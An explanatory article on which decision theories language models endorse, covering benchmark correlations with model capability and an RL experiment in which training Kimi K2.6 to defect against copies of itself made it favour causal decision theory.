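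The attitude questions are a rough measure. Most of them don't distinguish evidential from functional decision theory. Emery Cooper, who helped create the benchmark, examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with evidential theory and found only three on which the two theories clearly differed. Cooper also counted 16 questions on which someone who doesn't accept causal decision theory could still give the causal answer. One of these, quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes an assistant who notices that a program will learn to behave as causal decision theory recommends, and asks whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a person could think a warning unnecessary for many other reasons.

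### Why stronger models might reject causal answers

Nobody knows why the correlation is so strong. Stronger models may understand the arguments better and find those against causal decision theory more convincing. But philosophers who know the arguments well still disagree, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, taking both boxes was the most popular answer to Newcomb's problem, at 39%. Better understanding alone also might not explain why OpenAI's models follow the pattern less closely than Anthropic's.

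Training text is another possible explanation. Much of the writing on functional decision theory comes from LessWrong, a forum whose users favoured taking one box over two in Newcomb's problem by about nine to one in a 2013 survey. Anthropic may train its models on more of this text than other companies do, and other companies' models may absorb the same views by training on Claude's answers. This would fit the finding that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly for the correct decision theory. It doesn't fully explain why stronger models' answers tend further away from causal decision theory, unless those models absorb more of the text or its arguments.

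All models might instead share a slight leaning, which stronger ones express more consistently. The benchmark's creators tested this by comparing questions about the same scenario. If so, a model's attitude should depend on how well it understands that scenario. But its general capability still predicted its attitude after they controlled for that understanding.

Models may also say what they think people expect of them. In another set of tests, Claude Fable took both boxes by default, but took only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Alternatively, developers may increasingly train models to work in teams, which could favour theories that recommend cooperation.

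The 0.97 figure doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Among Anthropic's main models, the rejection of causal answers correlates just as strongly with release date, so anything that changed steadily from one Claude model to the next would fit about equally well. Anthropic has started to examine the matter itself, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 includes a decision theory evaluation.

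Endorsing a theory doesn't guarantee that a model can follow it, either. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models all chose one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then replaced the million dollars in the closed box with $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box averages about $991, while taking both averages about $1,010, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both. DeepSeek's model and xAI's Grok both did this calculation, but only DeepSeek's model switched to taking both boxes.

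### Training Kimi to defect

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the six models that switched from defecting to cooperating as similarity rose. When it was asked which decision theory was correct and didn't choose causal decision theory, it usually favoured functional decision theory or something close to it, so its play and its stated views seemed to agree. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how those views changed when researchers trained it to play differently.

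The researchers wrote 32 one-shot dilemmas in which Kimi faced another copy of itself. In one dilemma, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The dilemmas never contained words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi recognised the game anyway. In one answer from the start of training, Kimi considered the dominance argument at length, then chose to hold because its copy would reach the same conclusion.

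In each training step, Kimi answered every dilemma 16 times, each time giving its reasoning and a choice. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. The training then increased the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and decreased the probability of the rest.

Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator plays 7 other cooperators, for 1 point each, and 8 defectors, for −1 each, so it averages −1/15. A defector plays 8 cooperators, for 2 points each, and 7 other defectors, for 0, so it averages 16/15. Defectors score above the group's average of 1/2 and cooperators score below it, so the training makes defection more likely. But if all 16 had cooperated, each would have averaged 1.

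| Cooperators among the 16 answers | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A defector's grade is always 17/15 higher than a cooperator's, and the group average equals the share of answers that cooperate. Each shift towards defection therefore lowers that average, but training still rewards the shift because it compares answers within a group and never compares a cooperative group with a selfish one. Kimi's behaviour settled after 70 steps.

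This is the trap described earlier for learners that compare single actions. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues analysed it in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. It disappears if both copies also share the same random draws, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out.

An evidential theorist might also have defected in Kimi's games. If you know exactly how likely your copy is to cooperate, your own choice gives you no further evidence of what it will do. Even if you consider every probability equally likely, the chance of a match is only 2/3, as calculated earlier, which is below the 3/4 needed to justify cooperating with these payoffs. Some readers of the experiment thought that functional decision theory would recommend defecting too. Kimi could therefore have learned to defect without rejecting either theory, although the simplest argument for defecting comes from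 causal decision theory.

Across 1,000 answers, Kimi named causal decision theory as the correct theory 3.4 times as often after training as before. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change extended well beyond the games Kimi was trained on.

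The new view wasn't very consistent. Kimi called it irrational to cooperate with a twin in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the researchers asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have made it return to the arguments for cooperating.

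Each of Kimi's answers in training included written reasoning, so the training rewarded the causal arguments that led to defection as well as the defection itself. Kimi therefore may not have learned a way of playing first and then adopted a theory to match. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a model to choose without writing any reasoning, and then ask which theory it accepts.

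The result also seems to conflict with the trend on DTBench, where stronger models favour causal decision theory less. If developers trained their models in many situations like this one, stronger models should favour it more. One of the benchmark's developers takes the trend as evidence that companies don't yet do much of this kind of training. Training that rewards copies for succeeding as a team could also push models away from causal decision theory.

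The experiment weakens the claim that endorsing a theory and acting on it are separable, at least in language models, because changing how Kimi played also changed the theory it professed. Its play shifted to defection, but only about 32% of its purely evidential answers, on balance, became causal. Kimi seems to have kept its knowledge, since it still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly. When a model's stated theory matches its choices, an experimenter can't assume that the theory explains the choices, because training may have produced both.
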